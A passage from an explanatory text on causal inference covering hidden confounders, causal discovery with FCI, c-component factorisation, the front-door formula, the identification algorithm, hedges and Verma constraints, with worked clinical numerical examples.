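| Z = 0 | 2,400 | 432 (18.0%) | 2,400 | 432 (18.0%) |
| Everyone | 5,800 | 3,364 (58.0%) | 4,200 | 1,764 (42.0%) |

The bottom row gives the right answer. Splitting by Z and averaging with weights 0.52 and 0.48 gives 53.5% and 47.1%, a difference of only 0.06. (The paper prints both differences with a minus sign, but its probabilities give positive ones.) When Z = 1, the coins differ, so most people on either treatment are suited to it, but when Z = 0, most people are on the treatment that does not suit them.

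Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. Some, following Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, advise adjusting for anything recorded before treatment, while Pearl warns against it because of diagrams like this one. Ding and Miratrix calculate the bias in linear models. If each hidden cause has a correlation of 0.3 with each variable it influences, adjusting creates a bias of only about 0.008. This assumes that the two hidden causes are exactly independent. If their correlation is 0.2, and so are the other correlations, the estimate is biased with or without adjustment, but adjusting removes almost 30% of the bias. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is generally the better choice.

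In some diagrams, adjustment fails whichever measured variables the analyst chooses. Gorbach and colleagues discuss one with W → V → X → Y, X ↔ W and W ↔ Y. The path X ← V ← W ↔ Y is open unless the analyst conditions on V or W, but conditioning on either opens X ↔ W ↔ Y, since W is a collider there and V is its descendant. The effect can still be identified with a more complicated formula. The next section derives such formulas from c-components, the groups of variables that bidirected edges link.

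### Where diagrams come from

An analyst can take a diagram from a template such as the bandit diagram, build it from knowledge of the subject, or try to learn it from data. In medicine, researchers increasingly recommend building diagrams from the literature and expert knowledge, according to *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026).

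Knowledgeable people may still draw different diagrams. For *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026), three annotators judged whether an action directly affects a state in 781 pairs taken from quarterly financial data. They disagreed about 281 pairs. All three agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs that were finally labelled as having no direct effect, but on only 95 of the 222 labelled as having one.

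Discovery algorithms infer the diagram from independences in the data. Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a standard algorithm that allows for hidden variables, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge whenever it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables, then works out which way the remaining edges can point.

Suppose X and Y are independent but become dependent once we condition on Z. Z must then be a collider, and FCI returns X o→ Z ←o Y. The arrowheads mean that Z influences neither X nor Y. Each circle means that we can't determine that end of the edge from the records. X may influence Z, a hidden variable may influence X and Z, or both may be true. All these diagrams imply the same independences, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more records.

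The result is a partial ancestral graph, which shows the arrowheads and tails common to all diagrams in the class and a circle at each edge end where they differ. An arrow means that one variable influences another, perhaps through other variables. For the clinic's file, FCI would return only X o–o Y, which is consistent with treatment influencing recovery, recovery influencing treatment, or a hidden variable influencing both.

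Two variables can have a hidden confounder even if FCI's output has no bidirected edge (↔) between them. *FoundCause* (2026) explains that when one variable influences another and a hidden variable influences both, correct output does not mark the pair with ↔.

Sometimes the class of diagrams is narrow enough to identify an effect. Suppose the clinic's file also records which doctor was on duty, D, and whether treatment 1 was in stock, K. Both are associated with the treatment, X, but not with each other, and among patients on the same treatment neither is associated with recovery, Y. If a hidden variable influenced both treatment and recovery, X would be a collider on the path D → X ↔ Y. Comparing patients on the same treatment would then open that path and make D and Y dependent. Because D and Y are independent among these patients, there is no X ↔ Y edge, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y |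 x).

Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, call an unconfounded arrow of this kind visible. Their algorithm searches for a formula for the effect of an action that holds for every diagram in the class, and it succeeds in some cases where no adjustment set works.

This is consistent with Pearl's point that statistics alone cannot detect confounding, because the argument also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the records follows from the diagram and none is a coincidence. Gorbach and colleagues show how faithfulness can fail. If two independent variables follow the same normal distribution, their sum and difference are independent, even though both depend on the same two variables. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes violations of faithfulness as common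 in real data.

Finding hidden confounders is hard even in simulations. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) tested a new algorithm on systems of six variables, one of them hidden, and reports that it was useful for recovering arrows but had difficulty identifying the confounded pairs. Analysts can narrow the class of possible diagrams by telling FCI which edge marks to require or forbid, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes.

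Independence tests can also reject a diagram that someone has drawn. If the diagram implies that two variables are independent given a third, and the records clearly show otherwise, the diagram is wrong. Jeong and colleagues give an example of a diagram with seven measured variables that implies 753 independences, but only five need testing because the others follow from them.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence, since every diagram in the same class would pass. The clinic's diagram implies no independence, so no records could contradict it. Some diagrams with hidden variables imply further equality constraints, which the next section covers.

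### The dispute over drawing diagrams

The economist Guido Imbens argues in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) that the main difficulty is finding a believable diagram, and that working out what follows from it is much easier. He discusses one of Pearl's examples, about the effect of soil fumigation on crop yield. The diagram has five measured variables, including three counts of eelworms, a pest. Last season's eelworm population and the number of birds are hidden. The birds affect the yield only through the eelworms, and the effect of fumigation is identifiable.

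Imbens points out that birds may also eat seeds, which would require an arrow from birds to yield. The path fumigation ← last season's eelworms → birds → yield would then become fumigation ↔ yield in the projected diagram. The diagram would contain both that edge and fumigation → yield, as in the clinic example, so this one plausible arrow from a hidden variable would make the effect unidentifiable. Imbens adds that anyone can think of reasons for an arrow, but it is hard to convince an audience that one is absent, especially in the social sciences.

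Researchers often seem to leave hidden variables out of their published diagrams. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 health research articles published between 1999 and 2017. Of the 144 that made a diagram available, only 53 showed an unobserved variable. The median diagram contained 46% of the possible arrows, and leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

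Drawing every bidirected edge would avoid that criticism, but every X → Y would then have X ↔ Y beside it, and no variable's effect on anything it directly influences would be identifiable.

Defenders of diagrams reply that other methods need the same assumptions and make them less visible. In his blog review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman remarks that even people who think their model is purely quantitative are assuming a great deal about how their data relate to reality. Imbens prefers the potential outcomes approach, which defines an effect by comparing what would happen to the same person under each treatment. Analysts who use it with old records often assume that there is no hidden confounding given the recorded variables S. This assumption rules out X ↔ Y just as erasing the edge does. Pearl (2020) adds in *On Imbens’s Comparison of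 Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* that it is hard to tell which variables belong in S without a graph.

But the potential outcomes approach can require less of the analyst. Gorbach and colleagues note that the analyst need not specify how the variables in S influence one another, and that the approach can handle variables that influence each other in a cycle, which standard diagrams cannot represent. In a randomised trial, random assignment justifies the assumption without any diagram. Imbens also complains that writers on diagrams offer few substantial empirical examples. Pearl largely agrees, but blames economists for rejecting diagrams.

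Drawing the assumptions lets critics challenge them one at a time, as Imbens did with the birds, though it does not make them true. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) proposes that researchers who disagree about particular edges draw a diagram for each position. Two disputed variables with two plausible roles each make four diagrams. For every disputed role, the analyst must either cite evidence for the mechanism or state that the role is a hypothetical stress test.

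## How do c-components turn records into the effect of an action?

Once an analyst has settled on a diagram, they can calculate whether an effect is identifiable. *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects* (Tian and Pearl, 2002) introduced a method that splits the distribution of the records into factors, so that each hidden variable appears in only one of them. An action changes the mechanism behind one variable, so it alters one factor and leaves the others unchanged.

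### When nothing is hidden

Suppose a diagram has no bidirected edges. Each variable then depends on its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it, and on chance events that affect nothing else. The probability of a complete record v is a product with one term per variable, where pa_i stands for the values of V_i's parents:

P(v) = Π P(v_i | pa_i)

Take a recorded symptom S, a treatment X and recovery Y, with arrows S → X, S → Y and X → Y:

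P(s, x, y) = P(s) P(x | s) P(y | s, x)

Under do(x), the term P(x | s) drops out and the other terms keep their values:

P(s, y | do(x)) = P(s) P(y | s, x)

Summing over s gives Σ P(y | s, x) P(s), the regression formula from the first section. An analyst can do the same in a diagram of any size. If there are no hidden common causes, the analyst can compute every term from the records, so every effect is identifiable. Tian and Pearl add that measuring X, its parents and the outcome is enough to find the effect of X.

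### Grouping variables by their hidden causes

A hidden common cause spoils this product because it appears in two terms at once. Suppose a drug (X) works by lowering blood pressure (M), which helps patients recover (Y). Doctors tend to give the drug to frail patients, who recover less often, and the file omits frailty. Frailty has no influence on whether blood pressure falls. The diagram is:

X → M → Y, X ↔ Y

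With u for the hidden variable, the distribution of the records is:

P(x, m, y) = Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u)

The term for M does not contain u, so it can move in front of the sum:

P(x, m, y) = P(m | x) × [Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(y | m, u)]

The bracket does not split any further, because u ties the terms for X and Y together.

The same regrouping works in every diagram. A c-component (short for "confounded component") is a largest set of variables linked to one another by paths of bidirected edges only. A variable that no bidirected edge touches forms a component by itself, so the components here are {M} and {X, Y}. Terms that share a hidden variable always belong to the same component. The sum over all the hidden variables therefore breaks up into separate sums, one for each component. These sums are the c-factors, and their product is P(v):

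P(v) = Q[S₁] × Q[S₂] × … × Q[S_k]

Q[C] = Σ_u P(u) Π P(v_i | pa_i, u_i), with one term for each V_i in C

Here u_i stands for the hidden causes of V_i. The formula for Q[C] leaves out the terms for the variables outside C, as the truncated product above left out the term for the treatment. So Q[C] is the distribution of the variables in C when all other measured variables are set from outside. In the drug example, Q[M] is P(m | do(x, y)), and Q[X, Y] is P(x, y | do(m)).

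Latent projection handles a hidden variable that influences three measured variables by putting all three in one c-component. According to *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables* (2024), all diagrams with the same projection have the same identifiable effects.

### Computing the factors from the records

A c-factor is defined using hidden variables, but an analyst can compute it from the records alone. The analyst first lists the observed variables in a topological order, so that every variable comes after its parents. The chain rule of probability then gives P(v) as a product of terms P(v_i | all earlier variables). This factorization holds for any distribution and requires no causal assumptions. The c-factor of a component is the product of the terms for the variables in that component.

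For the drug, the order is X, M, Y and the chain rule gives P(x) P(m | x) P(y | x, m). Therefore:

Q[M] = P(m | x)

Q[X, Y] = P(x) P(y | x, m)

A diagram with two hidden causes shows why this works:

V₁ → V₂ → V₃ → V₄, V₁ ↔ V₃, V₂ ↔ V₄

Its components are {V₁, V₃} and {V₂, V₄}. The derivation removes the variables from the end of the order, one at a time:

1. The regrouping gives P(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) = Q[V₁, V₃] × Q[V₂, V₄].
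2. Sum both sides over v₄. Because V₄ has no children, v₄ appears only in its own term, which sums to 1. This leaves P(v₁, v₂, v₃) = Q[V₁, V₃] × Q[V₂].
3. Summing over v₃ in the same way leaves P(v₁, v₂) = Q[V₁] × Q[V₂], and summing over v₂ leaves P(v₁) = Q[V₁].
4. Now work back up by division. Line 3 gives Q[V₂] = P(v₁, v₂) / P(v₁) = P(v₂ | v₁).
5. Line 2 then gives Q[V₁, V₃] = P(v₁, v₂, v₃) / P(v₂ | v₁) = P(v₁) P(v₃ | v₁, v₂).
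6. Line 1 gives Q[V₂, V₄] = P(v₂ | v₁) P(v₄ | v₁, v₂, v₃).

Tian and Pearl prove the general rule by the same argument, using induction on the number of variables. The last variable in the order belongs to one component. Summing it out leaves a smaller diagram, and the induction hypothesis gives the factors of all the other components. Dividing P(v) by those factors leaves the factor of the component that contains the last variable.

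The divisions require nonzero denominators, so the usual theory assumes that every combination of values occurs with positive probability, which is a strong form of overlap.

### The front-door formula

The action do(x) removes P(x | u) from the drug example's second factor and leaves Q[M] alone. What remains of the second factor is Σ_u P(u) P(y | m, u), which the analyst cannot compute directly because nobody recorded u. But x appears nowhere else in that factor, and P(x | u) sums to 1 over x. Summing the factor over x therefore has the same result as deleting the term, and the records are sufficient for the summing:

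P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, m)

Here x′ is the treatment that patients in the records took, and x is the treatment being set. Pearl published this front-door formula in 1995, before the theory of c-components.

Suppose the file covers 1,000 patients, half of whom took the drug:

| Drug (X) | Blood pressure fell (M) | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
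| 1 | 1 | 450 | 171 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 31 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 189 | 0.42 |

In the raw records, 180 of the 500 patients on the drug recovered (0.36), against 220 of the 500 others (0.44), so the drug looks harmful. The formula begins with the effect of blood pressure. Half the patients took the drug, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.50 if everyone's blood pressure fell, and 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30 if nobody's did. Blood pressure falls in 90% of patients on the drug and 10% of the others. The two effects are therefore:

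P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32

The drug raises the recovery rate by 16 percentage points. We can check this with one hidden mechanism that would produce exactly these records. Half the patients are frail, and doctors give the drug to 80% of the frail and 20% of the rest. A patient's chance of recovery is 10%, plus 20 points if blood pressure falls and 40 points if the patient is not frail. If everyone took the drug, 10 + 18 + 20 = 48% would recover, and if nobody took it, 10 + 2 + 20 = 32% would recover.

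The calculation combines the effect of treatment on blood pressure with the effect of blood pressure on recovery. No hidden cause influences both treatment and blood pressure, so the records show the first effect directly. Treatment satisfies the backdoor criterion for the second effect, so we can estimate it by adjusting for treatment. In *A New Characterization of the Experimental Implications of Causal Bayesian Networks* (2002), Tian and Pearl derive the same formula by multiplying the two effects.

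The method loses precision because its estimate of 0.32 depends partly on the recovery rate of just 50 patients who took the drug but whose blood pressure did not fall. That rate has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the calculation. If the drug had always lowered blood pressure, there would be no such patients, and the formula would have no value to use for their recovery rate.

Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022) acknowledge in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* that several writers doubt the diagram often holds in practice. The drug must affect recovery only through blood pressure, which excludes X → Y. Blood pressure must also share no hidden cause with the drug or with recovery, which excludes X ↔ M and M ↔ Y. If frailty also made blood pressure harder to lower, the answer would be wrong.

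### Tian and Pearl's criterion

The front-door calculation replaced a deletion by a sum, which was possible because x appeared in only one term of its c-factor. It would also have appeared in the term of any child of X in the same component, a child being a variable that X has an arrow into. Tian and Pearl's criterion follows: the effect of X on all the other variables is identifiable exactly when no bidirected path joins X to a child of X. If S_X is the component that contains X, the effect is:

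P(all other variables | do(x)) = (P(v) / Q[S_X]) × Σ_x′ Q[S_X]

The fraction is the product of the untouched factors, and the sum is what the action leaves of the factor that contained X.

The reasoning so far proves that the effect is identifiable when there is no such path. For the converse, Tian and Pearl construct two models that share a diagram and a distribution of records but differ in the effect of X. The M-shaped diagram from the previous section is a small case:

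X → Y, X ↔ Z ↔ Y

Let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins, and let a ⊕ b be 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X | U₁ | U₁ |
| Z | U₁ ⊕ U₂ | U₂ |
| Y, before a random error flips it 10% of the time | U₂ | X ⊕ U₂ |

In the records of both models, X and Z look like two independent fair coins, and Y equals X ⊕ Z 90% of the time, so we could not tell the models apart however many records we had. If we set X to 0, Z and Y are unrelated in model A and agree half the time, while in model B they both follow U₂ and agree 90% of the time. The joint effect of X on Z and Y is therefore not identifiable.

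The criterion gives a more cheerful answer for the four-variable chain, in spite of its two hidden causes. V₁ has the child V₂, which belongs to the other component. The same is true of V₂ and its child V₃, and of V₃ and its child V₄. V₄ has no children. So the effect of each variable on all the rest is identifiable. For V₂, the criterion's formula gives:

P(v₁, v₃, v₄ | do(v₂)) = P(v₁) P(v₃ | v₁, v₂) Σ_v₂′ P(v₂′ | v₁) P(v₄ | v₁, v₂′, v₃)

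No adjustment set could have given the effect of V₂ on V₄, because V₂ ↔ V₄ joins them directly. If another hidden cause added V₂ ↔ V₃ to the diagram, all four variables would form a single component, and the criterion would fail for V₁, V₂ and V₃.

Tian and Pearl conclude that an analyst need not block every backdoor path between an action and a distant outcome. The analyst only needs to deal with hidden causes that connect the action to its immediate effects, so measuring an intermediate variable can make an effect identifiable. The clinic in the first section had X → Y with X ↔ Y and no intermediate variable. The drug example has the same kind of hidden confounder, but measuring a step between treatment and recovery makes the effect identifiable.

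### An algorithm for one chosen outcome

Decision-makers usually care about one outcome rather than all the variables. In the M-shaped diagram, the effect of X on Y alone is identifiable. Under either model, half the patients have Y = 1 whatever the value of X. No chain of arrows leads from Z to Y, so Z is not an ancestor of Y and the analyst can drop it. Without Z, no bidirected path joins X and Y, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x).

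A general algorithm alternates between dropping non-ancestors and splitting into components. Tian and Shpitser (2009) set it out in *On Identifying Causal Effects*. In plain pseudocode, for an action X and an outcome Y:

The procedure EFFECT(X, Y) splits the diagram into c-components S1, S2, ... and computes each Q[S] from the records. It then deletes X from the diagram, takes D to be Y together with its remaining ancestors, and splits D into c-components D1, D2, and so on. For each Di, it finds the component S that contains Di and computes Q[Di] as EXTRACT(Di, S, Q[S]). If any extraction fails, the procedure stops and reports failure. Otherwise, it multiplies the Q[Di] together and sums over every variable in D except Y to get the effect of X on Y.

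EXTRACT(C, T, Q[T])
  Keep only the variables in T and the edges among them.
  Let A be C together with its ancestors.
  If A = C:  return Q[T] summed over the variables outside C.
  If A = T:  fail.
  Otherwise:
     Q[A] = Q[T] summed over the variables outside A.
     Split A into c-components.
     Let T' be the one that contains C.
     Compute Q[T'] from Q[A].
     Return EXTRACT(C, T', Q[T'])
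```

The analyst can drop a non-ancestor because its value appears in no other remaining term, so its own term sums to 1, as happened with v₄ in the derivation above. To compute Q[T′] from Q[A], the analyst applies the rule for P(v) to Q[A] instead of P(v). The term for each variable is Q[A] summed over all later variables, divided by Q[A] summed over that variable and all later ones.

The previous section mentioned a diagram in which no adjustment set works but the effect of X on Y is still identifiable:

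W → V → X → Y, X ↔ W ↔ Y

Tian and Pearl's criterion does not settle the matter. The path X ↔ W ↔ Y joins X to its child, and every variable is an ancestor of Y, so there is nothing to drop at the start. The algorithm finds the effect as follows:

1. The components are {V} and {W, X, Y}, and Q[W, X, Y] = P(w) P(x | v, w) P(y | w, v, x).
2. Deleting X cuts Y off from its ancestors, so D is {Y}. The task is to extract Q[Y] from Q[W, X, Y].
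3. Among W, X and Y alone, the only arrow is X → Y, because W influenced X through V. W is no longer an ancestor of Y, so sum over it: Q[X, Y] = Σ_w P(w) P(x | v, w) P(y | w, v, x).
4. Without W, no bidirected edge connects X and Y, so they form separate components. Dividing Q[X, Y] by its sum over y gives Q[Y].

P(y | do(x)) = [Σ_w P(w) P(x | v, w) P(y | w, v, x)] / [Σ_w P(w) P(x | v, w)]

The fraction is the probability of y among people with X = x in an imagined trial that sets V from outside. There, W no longer influences X, and the path X ↔ W ↔ Y is blocked because W is a collider. Comparing people with different values of X within the trial therefore gives the effect of X. The analyst can use any value of v.

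The algorithm fails immediately in the clinic example. The whole diagram is one component, and Y's ancestors within it include X, so EXTRACT reaches the case A = T. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) prove in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that when such a procedure fails, the effect cannot be identified from the records and the diagram. The next section explains what goes wrong in those cases.

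Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), can derive the same formulas. Tian and Shpitser point out that it offers no general guidance on which rule to apply next, whereas each step of the algorithm is mechanical. The calculus also derives fewer effects than researchers once supposed. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that it can miss identifiable effects when the data are an arbitrary mixture of partial records and experiments.

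Choosing an action based on an observed variable W requires the effect of X among people with a particular value of W, written P(y | do(x), w). This effect equals P(y, w | do(x)) divided by P(w | do(x)), and the ratio is sometimes identifiable even when neither term is. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (Tian, 2004) gives an example with six variables. In its diagram, P(y, w | do(x)) is the product of Q[W], which the records do not determine, and a sum that they do. P(w | do(x)) also equals Q[W], so Q[W] cancels and the effect equals the sum.

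Knowledge that a diagram cannot express may help too. In *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, Chen and Darwiche (2025) consider the effect of job level on salary. An employee's degree influences both but is missing from the records, so the effect is not identifiable from the diagram alone. But suppose the company ignores degrees when it sets the job level of anyone with at least ten years' experience, and experience has no direct influence on salary. Then the salaries of those employees at each job level give the effect for everyone.

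The effect given by a formula still has to be estimated from a finite number of records, and c-factors can involve the probabilities of many variables at once. *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (2020) provides estimators for every identifiable effect of a single treatment on a single outcome.

### Equalities that the records must satisfy

The same calculations can expose a wrong diagram. In the four-variable chain, Q[V₂, V₄] is P(v₂ | v₁) P(v₄ | v₁, v₂, v₃). With V₃ outside the set, V₂ is not an ancestor of V₄, so summing over v₂ gives Q[V₄]:

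Q[V₄] = Σ_v₂ P(v₂ | v₁) P(v₄ | v₁, v₂, v₃)

By definition, Q[V₄] is the distribution of V₄ when the other variables are set from outside. It can depend on V₃, the only parent of V₄, but not on V₁. If the diagram is correct, the sum on the right-hand side must therefore be the same for every value of v₁, even though v₁ appears in it.

Suppose a fair coin U is the hidden cause of V₂ and V₄. When V₁ = 0, V₂ is 1 with probability 0.2 if U = 0 and 0.8 if U = 1. When V₁ = 1, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. When V₃ = 0, V₄ is 1 with probability 0.2 if U = 0 and 0.8 if U = 1. The records with V₃ = 0 then give:

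| V₁ | V₂ | P(v₂ given v₁) | P(V₄=1 given v₁, v₂, V₃=0) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.50 for both V₁ = 0 and V₁ = 1, although the probability of V₄ differs in every row. If V₁ also had an arrow into V₄ that raised the probability of V₄ by 0.1, the second sum would be 0.60 and the diagram without that arrow would be wrong.

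This equality is not an independence. Suppose V₃ is 0 with probability 0.8 when V₂ = 0, and 0.2 when V₂ = 1. Among records with V₃ = 0, V₄ is then 1 in 39% of those with V₁ = 0 and 56% of those with V₁ = 1. The table shows that V₄ still depends on V₁ after conditioning on V₂ as well. The diagram implies no independences, so FCI would join every pair of variables and leave every edge mark undetermined.

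Statisticians call such equalities Verma constraints, after an example that Thomas Verma and Pearl published in 1990, though James Robins had described constraints of this kind in 1986. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017) explain them as independences in a reweighted distribution in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*. Dividing P(v) by P(v₃ | v₁, v₂) gives the distribution that would result from setting V₃ from outside. V₁ can influence V₄ only through V₃, so V₁ and V₄ are independent in the reweighted distribution.

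*On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2002) gives a procedure for finding these constraints. It goes through the variables in topological order, repeatedly summing out descendants and splitting what is left into components. It finds a constraint whenever the resulting expression contains a variable that the c-factor cannot depend on. Another example comes from the diagram with W, V, X and Y, where the fraction for P(y | do(x)) must have the same value for every v.

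Tian and Pearl did not know whether their procedure finds every equality. Richardson and colleagues report that Evans later proved it does when all variables are categorical. Hidden causes can also imply inequalities, and *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026) covers both for a class of diagrams.

The drug diagram X → M → Y, X ↔ Y has no such constraint, so records of X, M and Y could never contradict it. Bhattacharya and Nabi propose adding a fourth variable, called an anchor, which must precede the treatment, be associated with it, and not directly influence the outcome. An anchor Z with arrows into X and M gives nearly the same diagram as the four-variable chain, with Z in place of V₁, and the same constraint, that Σ_x P(x | z) P(y | z, x, m) must not depend on z. An arrow X → Y would normally make this constraint fail, as would a hidden cause that M shares with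 X or Y.

Bhattacharya and Nabi simulated datasets of 200 to 20,000 records, some from diagrams that satisfy the front-door assumptions and some from diagrams that violate them. Their tests accepted about 95% or more of the correct diagrams, and accepted fewer of the wrong ones as the datasets grew. With 5,000 records, the average bias in the estimated effect was 0.04 when a test rightly accepted the assumptions and 0.28 when it wrongly accepted them.

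They then applied the method to smoking and heart disease in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American cohort. Hypertension was the intermediate variable, a history of hypertension was the anchor, and they adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and past heart disease. The test found no violation of the constraint (p = 0.5), and they estimated by the front-door method that smoking raises the risk of heart disease by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.1). A similar test rejected ordinary adjustment for the same recorded characteristics (p = 0.007).

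That result is weak support for the diagram. The diagram requires that smoking harm the heart only through hypertension, which few doctors would accept. The test can miss a violation when the dataset is small or the anchor is only weakly related to the treatment, and the Framingham analysis used the version that had been unstable in small simulated samples. Passing the test also means little unless faithfulness holds for equalities of this kind as well as for independences.

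## When do records not suffice, and which experiments fill the gap?

The algorithm in the previous section returns a formula for an effect unless the diagram contains a structure called a hedge. In that case, no number of records is enough to determine the effect, and the analyst has to measure another variable, add an assumption or find an experiment.

### Hedges

The smallest hedge is the clinic's diagram, X → Y with X ↔ Y, in which a hidden cause affects both the treatment and the variable that the treatment acts on directly. The same records can then fit opposite rankings of the treatments, as they did in the two clinic models.

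A hedge can also be larger. The front-door formula gave a drug's effect in the diagram X → M → Y, X ↔ Y, where X is the drug, M is a fall in blood pressure and Y is recovery. Suppose patients' diet, which the file also omits, influences both blood pressure and recovery, adding M ↔ Y to the diagram. The drug and blood pressure still share no hidden cause, but the path X ↔ Y ↔ M now connects them and the formula no longer works.

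In general, a hedge for the effect of X on Y is a pair of sets of variables, one inside the other, that meets three conditions:

- Each set, taken by itself, is a single c-component.
- The larger set contains X and the smaller one does not.
- Both sets have the same end points, and arrows within each set lead from its other variables to those end points. Each end point is Y or influences Y by a route that avoids X.

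The two sets are {X, Y} and {Y} in the clinic, and {X, M, Y} and {M, Y} in the drug diagram. The end point is Y in both cases. When the algorithm's step EXTRACT(C, T, Q[T]) fails, T and C are such a pair of sets.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, outline why records can't determine an effect when there is a hedge. They build two models in which every hidden cause is a fair coin and every variable is 1 if an odd number of its causes are 1, except that in the second model the variables in the smaller set don't depend on anything outside it. For the drug diagram, let U₁ be the coin behind X ↔ Y and U₂ the coin behind M ↔ Y. As before, a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1.

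| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X | U₁ | U₁ |
| M | X ⊕ U₂ | U₂ |
| Y, before a random error flips it 10% of the time | M ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ | M ⊕ U₂ |

In the records of both models, X and M look like independent fair coins, and Y is 1 in 10% of cases whatever the values of X and M. But if everyone takes the drug, 50% of patients in model A have Y = 1, compared with 10% in model B.

In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Huang and Valtorta, proved that such procedures are complete, meaning that they find a formula for every effect that the diagram and the records determine. Huang and Valtorta published their proof in two papers, including *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012), which first appeared at a 2006 conference. If the algorithm fails, two models always exist with the same diagram and the same records but different effects. Shpitser and Pearl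 extended the result to effects among people with a particular value of a recorded variable.

*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) corrects a mistake in the original wording of the hedge condition, though the algorithm was correct. The original wording implied that if the records determine the effect of setting two variables together, they must also determine the effect of setting either one alone. But in the diagram W → V → X → Y, V → Y, X ↔ W ↔ Y, the records determine the effect on Y of setting both V and X, but not the effect of setting X alone.

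### Measuring one more variable

A hedge shows where more knowledge would help. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) works out which single addition to a diagram would make an effect identifiable. The addition can be a hidden common cause that the analyst records, or an intermediate step along an arrow.

In the drug diagram with the hidden diet, recording any one of three more variables would make it possible to estimate the drug's effect. Recording frailty would allow ordinary adjustment, and recording diet would restore the front-door method. Recording a step between the drug and the fall in blood pressure, such as the level of the drug in the blood, would also work, because the drug would then have no hidden link to the first thing it affects. Recording a step between blood pressure and recovery would not help.

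Sometimes adding one variable is not enough. If a treatment acts on the outcome through two variables and shares a separate hidden cause with each, dealing with one hidden cause still leaves the other. The method also assumes that the new variable shares no hidden cause with anything else, which may be as hard to defend as the original diagram.

### What completeness does not cover

The completeness theorems apply when the analyst knows only the causal diagram and the records contain every combination of values. Stronger assumptions can make it possible to estimate an effect that the algorithm fails to identify.

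One kind of assumption concerns the shape of the equations. Suppose a clinic sends discount coupons (Z) to randomly chosen patients, the coupons affect how much of a drug they take (X), and a hidden cause affects both the dose and blood pressure (Y). The diagram Z → X → Y, X ↔ Y contains the clinic's hedge, so the records and the diagram alone don't determine the drug's effect. But if each unit of the drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by the same amount, the coupons' effect on blood pressure equals that amount times their effect on the dose. If the coupons raise the average dose by 2 units and lower average blood pressure by 6 points, the drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points per unit.

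The calculation fails if the coupons do not change the dose. Theorists call an effect generically identifiable when it can be calculated except in such special cases. *Robust Identifiability in Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference* (2022) argues that, in practice, small changes in the data should also not change the answer by a huge amount. If the coupons raised the dose by only 0.02 units, an error of 0.01 in that figure could double the estimate.

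Another kind of assumption is that an influence is absent in particular circumstances. In Chen and Darwiche's example of flight delays, the hidden country of departure has no influence on the treatment among short flights, and none on delays among long flights once the treatment is known. A direct comparison is therefore valid within each group, and the analyst can average the two results. This requires knowing that every flight is either short or long, since a third kind might be confounded. Chen and Darwiche show that knowing a variable's possible values does not help by itself for a diagram like those above, but can help when combined with knowledge of where an influence is absent.

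Even when the algorithm returns a formula, that formula may be undefined without overlap. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) points out that earlier work on combining experiments ignored this assumption, although the rules for deriving formulas depend on it. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that most effects would not be identifiable without some overlap condition, even when nothing is hidden. But the analyst often doesn't need every combination of values to have positive probability, and for ordinary adjustment the overlap condition from the first section is enough.

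Overlap can fail completely, as when researchers try to separate the effects of surgery from those of the anaesthesia that comes with it. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) considers using the front-door formula within a group of patients who never receive the treatment. The analyst would have to find every such group, which is difficult when the records include many patient characteristics.

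### An experiment on a different variable

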